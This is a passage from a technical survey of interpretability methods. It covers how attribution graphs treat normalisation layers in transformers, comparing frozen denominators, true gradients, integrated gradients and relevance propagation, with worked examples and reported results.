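Subtracting the mean is linear, so freezing the denominator keeps the $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ term and loses only the $zz^\top$ term. The vectors $\mathbf{1}$ and $z$ are perpendicular, and both have length $\sqrt d$. Trochelmann and colleagues use these facts to prove that the bracket is an orthogonal projection that removes those two directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

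With two coordinates, LayerNorm's output depends only on which coordinate is larger. It turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-1, 1)$, and does the same to every other vector whose second coordinate is larger. Its true Jacobian at $(3, 4)$ is therefore zero, but the Jacobian computed with the denominator held fixed is not. The running example uses RMSNorm for this reason.

Real models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so an error in one direction is negligible for some purposes. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) compared ordinary RMSNorm with a "detached" version that has exactly the frozen Jacobian, using untrained networks, 256 coordinates wide, that normalise the stream after every addition. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that survive passage through the whole network, never differed between the two versions by more than 0.4% of full rank.

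The frozen Jacobian is wrong only for the component of a change along $x$. A change in a random direction has almost no such component, so the error is small. The approximation is less suited to attribution, because $x$ is the sum of all the contributions that the graph is meant to explain.

### Why true gradients sum to zero

An obvious repair would be to compute the edges with the true gradient. For a contribution $v$ with frozen edge $E_v = w\cdot v/r$, multiplying the true gradient by $v$ gives

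$$G_v = E_v - \frac{x\cdot v}{|x|^2}\,h .$$

$x\cdot v/|x|^2$ is $v$'s share of the stream's squared length. The shares of all contributions add up to one, though individual shares can be negative. The frozen edges add up to $h$, so the gradient contributions add up to $h - h = 0$.

In the running example, with $A = (3,0)$, $B = (0,4)$ and the encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$, A has an edge of 0.6 and 9/25 of the squared length, so its gradient contribution is $0.6 - 0.36 = 0.24$. B has an edge of 0.4 and 16/25 of the squared length, so its gradient contribution is $0.4 - 0.64 = -0.24$. The two gradient contributions sum to zero, although the preactivation is 1.0.

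The terms cancel because normalisation removes the scale of its input. Zhang and Sennrich point out that $\text{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)$, so rescaling the input of RMSNorm leaves its output unchanged. Then $h(\alpha x) = h(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, and differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\nabla h\cdot x = 0$. The terms $\nabla h\cdot v$ therefore sum to zero however $x$ is split into contributions $v$.

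In practice the small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator keeps the sum from being exactly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked it out for LayerNorm without its gain and bias. They were studying relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output's value backwards through a network, and they wanted the scores of a layer's inputs to add up to the scores of its outputs. With the true gradient, they proved,

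$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a value times its gradient, $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, a millionth of the total gets through. Treating the denominator as a constant restores the full sum, and they adopted that as their rule.

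The true gradient cannot be used to divide a logit among its sources, because the final normalisation layer makes the gradient contributions of everything in the final residual stream add up to about zero, whether the logit is 2 or 20.

The gradient contributions show whether a small increase in a source would raise or lower the target's preactivation. When $h$ is positive, $G_v$ is positive for a source that supplies a larger share of the preactivation than of the squared length. B supplies 40% of the preactivation and 64% of the squared length, so $G_B$ is negative. Although B's edge is positive, a small increase in B would lower the target's preactivation, because the larger denominator would reduce A's contribution by more than B's would grow.

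### Removing a contribution

For a large change, neither Jacobian is needed, since the exact answer takes two lines. Removing $v$ leaves the stream $x - v$, whose squared length is $|x|^2 - 2x\cdot v + |v|^2$. Dividing by $d$ gives the new denominator $r'$, and the target reads what is left of the stream through it:

$$r'^2 = r^2 - \frac{2\,x\cdot v - |v|^2}{d}, \qquad h' = \frac{r}{r'}\,(h - E_v).$$

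(For LayerNorm, first subtract from $x$ and $v$ their own means.) The frozen graph predicts $h - E_v$. Its error is therefore

$$\left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right)(h - E_v),$$

the relative change in scale times everything that remains.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for logits while studying why removing an attention head often does less damage than its direct contribution suggests. This happens partly because the removal shrinks the final normalisation denominator, which makes the rest of the logit larger.

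In the example, removing B shortens the stream from 5 to 3. A's contribution grows from $3/5$ to $3/3$, so the preactivation stays at exactly 1.0. B's edge of 0.4 correctly gives B's share of the original preactivation, even though removing B has no effect on the total. The table compares this change and some others with the predictions from the frozen edges and the true gradient. All the numbers are changes from 1.0.

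| Change to the stream | Actual change | Frozen edges predict | True gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve B | +0.11 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Remove B | 0 | −0.40 | +0.24 |
| Flip the sign of B | −0.80 | −0.80 | +0.48 |
| Halve A | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Remove A | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| Halve both | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Remove both | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

When B is halved, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.12, close to the true rise of about 0.11, while the frozen edge has the wrong sign. When B is removed entirely, the gradient's prediction doubles to 0.24, but the true change is zero. As B shrinks, the preactivation rises from 1.0 to a peak of about 1.12, then falls back to 1.0, and a linear estimate from the starting point cannot capture that reversal. The peak occurs when B is at three eighths of its original size, where the stream is $(3, 1.5)$ and points in the same direction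 as the encoder vector.

The frozen edge is exactly right when B's sign flips, because $(3,-4)$ is as long as $(3,4)$. The same is true of any contribution perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graph for acronyms by flipping the signs of features instead of setting them to zero. If those features were nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, the flips would have changed the denominators very little, at least in the first layers to read the altered stream. Such a test can therefore confirm an edge that would wrongly predict the effect of setting the feature to zero.

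Removing both contributions leaves RMSNorm with a vector of zeros as input. The constant $\varepsilon$ makes it return zero, so the prediction with the denominator frozen is correct again. Removing A alone lowers the output by 0.5 and removing B alone leaves it unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1.0, so the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect.

These disagreements arise because how a value is composed and what would change it are different questions. For example, suppose a candidate wins 60 of 100 votes in one district and 40 of 100 in another, for 50% overall. The weaker district supplied 20 of those 50 percentage points, but without it the candidate's share would rise to 60%.

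Frozen edges show how the value is composed. They sum to that value and do not depend on any alternative to the prompt. The true gradient measures the effect of a small change, and the removal formula gives the effect of one particular large change. A frozen edge of 0.4 from B therefore does not mean that the value would have been 0.4 lower without B.

### When is the frozen edge a good prediction?

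The frozen prediction is close when $r'$ is close to $r$, which requires $2x\cdot v - |v|^2$ to be small compared with $|x|^2$. A contribution meets this condition if it is much shorter than the stream and nearly perpendicular to it. Many features should qualify, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

Suppose a feature's contribution is 5% as long as the residual stream vector and perpendicular to the rest of it. Removing the feature raises the scale factor $r/r'$ to only 1.001. If the feature supplied 10% of a target's preactivation, the preactivation falls by 9.9%, very close to the 10% that the edge predicts.

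If the same contribution points partly along the stream, with a cosine of 0.3 between them, the scale factor becomes 1.014 and the preactivation falls by 8.7%, which is still tolerably close to the edge's prediction. But if the feature supplied only 1% of the preactivation, removing it raises the preactivation by 0.4%, where the edge predicts a fall of 1%. For a positive $h$, removing a source raises the preactivation whenever the source's share of it is smaller than the relative fall in the denominator, $1 - r'/r$. For B, both numbers are exactly 0.4, so removal left the preactivation unchanged.

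Weak edges are therefore the least reliable predictions. Shrinking the intervention does not help, because halving $v$ roughly halves both the edge's prediction and the missing term. For very small changes, the error as a fraction of the edge approaches the source's share of the squared length divided by its share of the preactivation. In the extreme case of a zero edge, the graph has no arrow, but the source still rescales the target.

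Holding the denominator fixed is riskier for changes to groups of features than for changes to single ones. If 50 features are perpendicular to each other and to the rest of the stream, and each is 5% as long as the stream, together they make up 12.5% of its squared length. After they are all removed, normalisation makes whatever remains about 7% larger than before. Researchers often intervene on groups because a single feature tends to have too little effect to measure.

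Holding the denominator fixed can be especially misleading for logits, because a logit can be much larger than any one contribution to it. Suppose a component contributes 0.3 to a logit of 15, measured relative to the average logit. If removing the component shrinks the denominator enough to make $r/r' = 1.02$, the new logit is $1.02 \times 14.7 = 14.994$. The frozen edge predicts a drop of 0.3, but the actual drop is 0.006.

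One should also expect the denominator to shrink. Rushing and Nanda suggest that model components are often correlated, so a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to write in a direction that other components have also written in, and removing it noticeably shortens the residual stream. In an extreme case, they found that zeroing the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could be affected, could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct contribution had been positive.

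Choosing the difference between two logits as the target reduces this problem. The common factor $r/r'$ multiplies the difference, so it changes the difference little when the two tokens are nearly tied. Apart from the effect of any constant bias, the final denominator can't change which token is ahead. It scales all the logits together, which makes the model more or less confident.

Inside the model, rescaling can also switch features on or off. If the target in the example has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.05, it is inactive on the prompt, and halving B makes it active at 1.11. The frozen edges predict that it stays inactive. The error then spreads through whatever the target writes. *One Nonlinearity Left* describes an eight-layer toy network without attention in which changes in the denominator caused all of the small error one layer after an intervention, but features crossing their thresholds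 caused most of the larger error in later layers.

The true gradient has the opposite strengths. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used it to estimate the effect of swapping one activation for its value on another prompt. The estimates were decent for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Normalisation is only one possible cause, since the gradient there ran through every nonlinear part of the model. But the pattern fits the example, where the gradient did well on half of B and badly on all of it.

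### Growth of the residual stream

The denominator also changes systematically with depth. In pre-norm models nothing scales the stream back down between blocks, so it tends to grow.

How fast the residual stream grows depends on what the blocks write to it. Everett derives the rate for an untrained network of feedforward blocks. Each block reads a normalised vector, so its output has a roughly fixed size, and with random weights this output is nearly perpendicular to the stream. Their squared lengths therefore add. With ReLU and standard settings, the stream's squared length after $\ell$ blocks is about $d\,(1 + \ell/2)$, which makes the stream five times its original length after 48 blocks.

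The residual stream can grow more steeply in trained models. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the length of the stream at each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. It grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. Given random inputs of a standard size, the MLPs also produced outputs that grew at this rate from layer 30 to layer 43, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights. *SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports near-exponential growth in pre-norm models, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats growth with depth as well known.

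Heimersheim and Turner offer a tentative explanation. A model may need to remove old information from the stream. To erase a vector $v$, a later block would have to write $-v$, but the block receives only the normalised stream, so it would have to predict the denominator to get the size right. It is easier to write new information a little larger each time and let the next normalisation layer shrink the old. They say they don't know whether this is the real reason, and their survey has exceptions. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream shrinks over some layers, and the first token of a prompt follows a different pattern.

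This growth affects the later blocks because the same update barely turns a long stream but can turn a short one substantially, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. Trochelmann and colleagues give a matching bound for LayerNorm, in which a small change to the stream alters the layer's output by at most the size of the change times the largest gain divided by $\sigma$. *SiameseNorm* argues that later layers are therefore under pressure to learn ever larger outputs, which would add to the growth.

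In an attribution graph, all of this appears only as smaller edge weights. Suppose a feature writes a vector at layer 5 of GPT2-XL and no later layer changes it. A target at layer 41 receives about a fifth of what an identical target at layer 5 would. The graph gives the edge to the layer 41 target a small weight, but has no edges showing that the layers in between caused the reduction.

Suppose the example has a third coordinate and a later feature C writes $(0, 0, 12)$, so that the stream becomes $(3, 4, 12)$, with length 13. The target's encoder vector is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, which has no component in C's direction, so C's edge is zero. But the greater length reduces A's edge from 0.6 to 0.23 and B's from 0.4 to 0.15, and the preactivation falls from 1.0 to 0.38. The graph attributes the target's weak activation to small contributions from A and B and none from C, even though removing C from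 the stream would bring the preactivation back to 1.0.

If C had instead written $(-3, 0, 0)$ and cancelled A, the graph would have shown a negative edge from C as large as A's positive one. An attribution graph can therefore show when a later feature erased information by subtracting it, but when a later feature shrinks the same information by increasing the normalisation denominator, the graph has no edge from that feature to the target.

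## What other rules carry attribution through a normalisation layer, and does its position matter?

Freezing the denominator is one way to divide a target's preactivation among its sources. The table compares it with three other rules on the running example. In that example, a layer divides the sum of A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 4) by its length, and a target with the encoder vector (1, 0.5) has a preactivation of 1.0. The last column shows how much computation each rule takes in a whole model.

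| Rule | A | B | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient times contribution | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 | one backward pass per target |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.57 | −1.57 | 1.0 | one backward pass per target and step |
| Frozen denominator | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | one backward pass per target |
| Exact removal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | one forward pass per source |

Exact removal recomputes the denominator and everything after it, so it gives the true effect of deleting a source. But these effects don't add up to the preactivation, and a graph with 7,500 features would need 7,500 extra runs of the model.

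### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. With the zero vector as baseline, a contribution $v$ to the stream $x$ receives

$$\text{IG}_v = \int_0^1 \nabla h(\alpha x)\cdot v \; d\alpha .$$

Integrating a derivative gives back the total change, so the scores of all contributions add up to $h(x) - h(0)$, even though the method doesn't treat any part of the model as constant.

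Normalisation layers cause trouble when the path starts at zero. Because the layer removes the scale of its input, $h(\alpha x)$ stays at 1.0 along almost the whole path. Nearly all of the rise from 0 to 1.0 happens close to zero, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator still matters. For a layer that divides by $\sqrt{|x|^2+\varepsilon}$, the integral works out to

$$\text{IG}_v \approx E_v + (L-1)\,G_v, \qquad L = \operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right),$$

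where $E_v$ is the frozen edge and $G_v$ the gradient contribution. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $L$ is about 9.2, which gives the 2.57 and −1.57 in the table. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the scores become 2.29 and −1.29. The constant barely affects the model's output, yet it changes the attribution considerably.

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over a few steps. Ten evenly spaced steps from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$ all fall on the flat part of the path. The resulting attributions are 0.70 for A and −0.70 for B, which again sum to zero.

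A different baseline avoids this. Circuit studies often use the activations from a second prompt as the baseline, so the path need not pass near zero. If the path instead changes only B, from absent to present, integrated gradients gives B a score of exactly 0, which is the true effect of removing it. But each source then needs its own path, and the scores no longer add up to the preactivation.

### The relevance rule for LayerNorm

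As layer-wise relevance propagation passes an output's value backwards, each layer distributes all the relevance it receives among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. For a linear layer $y_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$\mathcal{R}(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} W_{i'j}}\;\mathcal{R}(y_j).$$

Ali and colleagues propose holding LayerNorm's denominator $\sigma$ constant. Without its gain and bias, LayerNorm is then a linear layer with weights $C/\sigma$, where $C$ subtracts the mean. The factor $1/\sigma$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the relevance propagation rule. For RMSNorm, $C$ is the identity matrix, so each coordinate passes on the relevance it receives.

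This rule gives the same numbers as the frozen edge. Suppose a target reads the normalised vector $y$ through a vector $u$, which combines the gain and the encoder vector. Each coordinate of $y$ has the relevance $u_j y_j$. Inserting this into the rule, the sum below the fraction line cancels against $y_j$ and leaves

$$\mathcal{R}(x_i) = \frac{x_i}{\sigma}\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_j .$$

Each $x_i$ is the sum of what all the sources wrote to that coordinate. If we replace $x_i$ with $v_i$, the amount from a single source, and sum over the coordinates, we get $v^\top C u/\sigma$, the frozen edge.

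Ali and colleagues recommend calling PyTorch's stop-gradient function, `detach()`, on each LayerNorm denominator and attention pattern, then multiplying the resulting gradient by the input. Hanna and Ameisen detach the same two quantities to build their feature graphs. Ali and colleagues wanted scores that add up to the output, whereas researchers who trace circuits wanted a linear path between two features, so that the connection would have a definite weight.

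Ali and colleagues also measured how much each of the two changes helped. They replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, then restored the words in order of relevance. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence in the right class should recover quickly. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for three of their nine datasets (higher is better).

| Rule | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
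|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention pattern frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm denominator frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Freezing only the denominator beat freezing only the attention pattern on all nine datasets. In a test of whether the scores add up to the output, their sum followed the output closely when both parts were frozen, apart from small gaps that the paper attributes to bias terms. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, the sum of the true-gradient scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

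### Predicting the effect of a swapped activation

Relevance scores can also approximate the effects of interventions. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. It does this by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method but replaces the gradient with the coefficients from relevance propagation.

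They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave an OBJECT to A", with real names and words filled in, and swapped the two names to make the second prompt in each pair. They then computed the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects of replacing the activations. The table shows four of their eight models, with the gradient's correlation first and RelP's second.

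| Part of the model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.77 |
| Attention outputs | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| MLP outputs | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

Swapping two names is a large change that probably leaves most activations about as long as before, which could explain why RelP does better even though only the true gradient includes the change in the denominator. Flipping the sign of B in the running example is a similar change, and there the frozen edge was exact while the gradient had the wrong sign. A test that deleted components might favour RelP less.

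RelP also changes the rules for the MLP, so the gain does not come from normalisation alone. The activation function GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between zero and one, and RelP freezes that factor. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gated MLPs, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A gradient would credit the input once through each factor and so count the product twice, so RelP halves the credit. It uses the ordinary gradient for attention. Each estimate still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On circuits of sparse autoencoder features, RelP was about as faithful as ten-step integrated gradients.

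### Relevance through the attention pattern

Relevance methods differ more in how they treat attention than in how they treat normalisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the main division, between methods that hold the attention pattern fixed, as Ali and colleagues do, and AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed the second approach in *AttnLRP* so that the scores would cover the whole transformer. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass and also scores activations inside the model.

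AttnLRP does well in some tests of circuits. The benchmark in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes scores for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. The true gradient times the activation scored 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks, compared with 0.72 to 1.19 for AttnLRP and 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, the three methods' scores were within 0.04 of each other.

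In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison. They masked each word of a text in turn, recorded how much BERT's predicted logit changed, and correlated these changes with each method's scores.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
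| Attention pattern frozen | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The gap between the last two rows comes from the rules for attention, so it is not evidence about normalisation. On the short reviews, freezing the attention pattern helped most in the middle and later layers. But even a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the true effects unexplained, and the advantage almost disappears on long reviews. You et al. also note that masking a word can give the model an unusual input.

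Another problem with splitting credit between the factors of a product is that the scores depend on how the factors are grouped. AttnLRP gives half of a product's relevance to each factor, so for $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the grouping $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove all 24. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

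Freezing a denominator also involves choosing how to divide credit between two factors. RMSNorm multiplies $x$ by $1/r$, where $r$ also depends on $x$, and the relevance rule gives all the credit to $x$. This makes the scores add up, but RMSNorm itself doesn't require that split.

### One linear map for a whole model

Freezing enough parts of a language model makes the whole model linear for one prompt. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, froze, or detached, the normalisation denominators, the attention patterns and the nonlinear factors inside the MLPs. Swish, for instance, is $x$ times a sigmoid of $x$, and Golden froze the sigmoid. Differentiating what remained gave one matrix per input token, the "detached Jacobian". Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final output vector.

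The relative error was below $10^{-13}$ in double precision for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, while the ordinary Jacobian's error was far larger. For an eight-token prompt, the calculation took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. The exact method requires linear layers without bias terms and must recompute the matrices for every prompt.

Golden then tried to interpret these matrices. For Llama 3.2 3B on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. On the output side, some of them corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". On the input side, they corresponded to words from the prompt and others with no clear relation to it.

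The tiny error shows that the frozen model reproduces the original model's output, but it is little evidence that the matrices describe how the model works. For a single token with embedding $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/|x|^2$ also reproduces $y$ exactly, yet it contains no information about the model beyond that output. There is more reason to think Golden's matrices describe how the model works, because they follow the model's own steps. But Golden points out that they do not describe the model's output for even slightly different inputs.

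### Edges that pass through MLPs

Attribution graphs normally stop gradients at every MLP, because transcoder features represent what the MLPs do. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let gradients through the MLPs because they wanted to know what training on reasoning had changed in a model. At each layer, they kept the original model's MLP and trained a small transcoder beside it to supply the difference between the original and the retrained MLP. The nodes of their graph are the features of these adapters, the input tokens and the output logits.

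The edges come from relevance propagation, which continues through the original model's MLPs, so an edge can include influence that travels from one adapter feature through several original MLPs to another adapter feature. The graph does not count this influence twice, because the original MLPs are not nodes. But an edge no longer has a simple weight made from a decoder vector, attention matrices and an encoder vector, and the graph does not show what happens between the two features.

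One graph traces why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes "Wait" after it has correctly solved a competition problem. The main contributions come from adapter features that promote hesitation words. Those features depend mostly on the input tokens and on features that activate only on the chat template's fixed formatting tokens, which mark the parts of a conversation. The answer, "70", contributes almost nothing. Hu and colleagues infer that the changes from training trigger the hesitation by reflex, without checking the answer, though the original MLPs might check it.

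Hu and colleagues tested the graph by removing every adapter feature of these two kinds, about 5,600 out of 229,000. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and responses became about half as long. Adding only these features to a model with the original MLPs restored the full frequency. This supports the choice of features, but they did not test whether another attribution rule would also have found them.

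### Models that normalise a block's output

The calculations so far assume that a model normalises only the input to each block. Other arrangements put different factors on a direct path between two features. In the table, $f$ is an attention or MLP block, and $N$ and $N'$ are normalisation layers.

| What the model normalises | Update | Normalisation on a direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Block input (Llama, Qwen) | $x + f(N(x))$ | the one before the target |
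| Block output (OLMo-2, OLMo-3) | $x + N(f(x))$ | the one after the source |
| Both (Gemma 2) | $x + N'(f(N(x)))$ | one after the source, one before the target |
| The sum (original transformer, BERT) | $N(x + f(x))$ | every one between source and target |

Researchers often multiply an attention head's activations by its output matrix to find what the head adds to the residual stream. This shortcut is wrong under the second arrangement, which OLMo models use, because the product still has to pass through a normalisation layer before it reaches the stream.

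Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the resulting error on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct while trying to find which components write along a direction linked to refusing requests. The contributions of all heads, all MLPs and the embedding should have added up to the stream's actual value along that direction, but their sum was 3.05 times that value. An automatic check missed the error because it required only that the ratio of the sum to the actual value be at least 0.90.

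The remedy is to freeze the denominator on the output side as well. If $u$ is the full output of a block before normalisation, each head's part of it is multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_k u_k^2 + \varepsilon}} .$$

This brought the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. The check now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10, so it catches sums that are too large as well as too small. For comparison, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1, which normalises only block inputs and needs no correction.

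Each block has its own gain and denominator, so leaving them out exaggerates some blocks more than others. The correction raised the MLPs' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384, so a ranking of components from the uncorrected numbers could have been wrong. The ratio is a limited test, since errors in different components could cancel along the one direction it measures.

Output-side normalisation also changes which effects a frozen denominator leaves out. In OLMo, each block reads the stream without normalising it first. If another block writes the long vector C = (0, 0, 12) from the earlier example, the target's preactivation stays at 1.0 instead of falling to 0.38. But if a single block produces both A and B, its output normalisation divides them by their joint length, and removing B enlarges A just as before. This rescaling affects only the parts of one block's output. There are fewer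 of these than in the whole stream, so each is probably a larger share of the total, and freezing the denominator may approximate changes to them less accurately.

Gemma 2 normalises before and after each block, and a gradient-based library can handle both normalisations in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen describe freezing the denominators of "any layer normalization terms", which covers both positions. The backward pass then applies the output gain automatically, as long as the gradient and the decoder vector refer to the same point in the model. A transcoder that predicts the MLP's output before the second normalisation needs the gradient from that point. If it predicts the normalised output instead, the edge needs no output gain because the transcoder has already learned the division, but the graph can't show the rescaling separately.

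*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the *circuit-tracer* library with existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B-IT to judge whether generated code is correct, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the relevance rule for normalisation to Gemma2-2B. Golden's reconstruction also works for Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, both of which normalise block outputs. Freezing the denominators is therefore exact on the prompt wherever the normalisation layers are, provided the calculation includes all of them.

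### Normalisation that changes with the timestep

Diffusion transformers add a further complication. In FLUX.1[schnell], the image generator that Mazur and colleagues studied, the scale and shift after each LayerNorm are not fixed weights. The model computes them from the current denoising step and a summary of the text prompt. It also computes a gate, a vector that multiplies a block's output coordinate by coordinate before the output joins the stream:

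$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{gate} \odot \text{MLP}(\text{AdaLN}(x_{\text{mid}})).$$

AdaLN is a LayerNorm with this variable scale and shift. For one prompt at one denoising step, the scale, shift and gate are all constants, so only the usual denominator needs freezing. The edge from a source feature becomes

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,(q \odot \text{gate})^\top \text{dec}_s ,$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to the stream after the source's block. Error nodes pass through the same gate. Input embeddings do not, because they enter the stream directly.

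In a language model, the direct connection between two features at one position keeps the same sign whatever the prompt, but in FLUX it can change sign between denoising steps because the scale and gate can change each coordinate differently. Suppose two coordinates contribute 0.5 and −0.3 to a virtual weight, for a total of 0.2. If the gate for the first coordinate falls to a fifth of its value at another step, the total becomes −0.2. A feature that promotes another early on could therefore suppress it later, even though their decoder and encoder vectors stay the same.

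Mazur and colleagues therefore build a separate graph for each denoising step. They also give the transcoders the timestep as an input, because the distribution of MLP inputs shifts from step to step. Without the timestep, the transcoders for the text half of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The resulting graphs recover a known shift in such models, from drawing mainly on the prompt in early steps to drawing more on the partly formed image in later ones. Mazur and colleagues found the same shift in FLUX.1[dev], where the modulation also depends on a setting for how closely the image should follow the prompt.

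## How are sparse autoencoder features linked when a nonlinear block lies between them?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave the model's MLPs in place, so the path from an SAE feature in the residual stream after one layer to a feature after the next runs through attention heads, an MLP and the normalisation layers before them. No fixed matrix describes that path for every input, so researchers link the two features by calculating a derivative on the prompt.

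### The derivative through a layer

Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder vectors of the upstream SAE, and the rows of $E$ the encoder vectors of the downstream SAE. $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer between them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the graph between the two SAEs as

$$W = E\,J\,D, \qquad W_{ji} = \text{enc}_j^\top\, J\,\text{dec}_i .$$

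The entry $W_{ji}$ is the rate at which the preactivation of downstream feature $j$ changes as the activation of upstream feature $i$ grows. One directional derivative along $\text{dec}_i$ gives column $i$ of $W$, which covers every downstream feature.

Most of the experiments below use the small Pythia models, where attention and the MLP both read the stream at the start of the layer. There the Jacobian is

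$$J = I + J_{\text{Attn}}\,J_{\text{LN}_1} + J_{\text{MLP}}\,J_{\text{LN}_2},$$

with the identity $I$ for the bypass along the residual stream. Li calculates $J$ at one token position and treats only the keys and values of earlier positions as constants. The attention weights and normalisation denominators can respond to a change, unlike in a transcoder graph. $W$ therefore includes, for small changes, the rescaling that a frozen denominator leaves out.

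However, the edges no longer divide up the target's preactivation. Scaling up the stream vector $x$ does not change the output of either normalisation layer, so $Jx = x$, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominators. If each edge into feature $j$ is multiplied by its source's activation, these products and the contributions of the upstream SAE's bias and reconstruction error add up to $\text{enc}_j\cdot x$, which leaves out everything the layer itself added. $W$ is therefore much better suited to predicting the effect of a change than to breaking down a feature's preactivation.

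### Attribution patching

Researchers usually measure how much an activation matters by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace the activation $a$ with its value from a second prompt, and record how some measure $m$ of the output changes. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Each activation requires a separate run, so patching is too slow for hundreds of thousands of features.

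*Attribution Patching* introduced a linear estimate that covers all activations at once:

$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If there is only one prompt, $a_{\text{patch}}$ can be set to zero. Multiplying a column of $W$ by the change in its source's activation gives the same estimate, but for the next layer's preactivations instead of the model's output.

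The slope at one point can predict the effect of a large change poorly. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, its softmax has almost no slope, even if a larger change would move the weight elsewhere. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can miss important components. One of its corrections recomputes the attention weights exactly and keeps the linear estimate for the rest.

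### Sparse Feature Circuits

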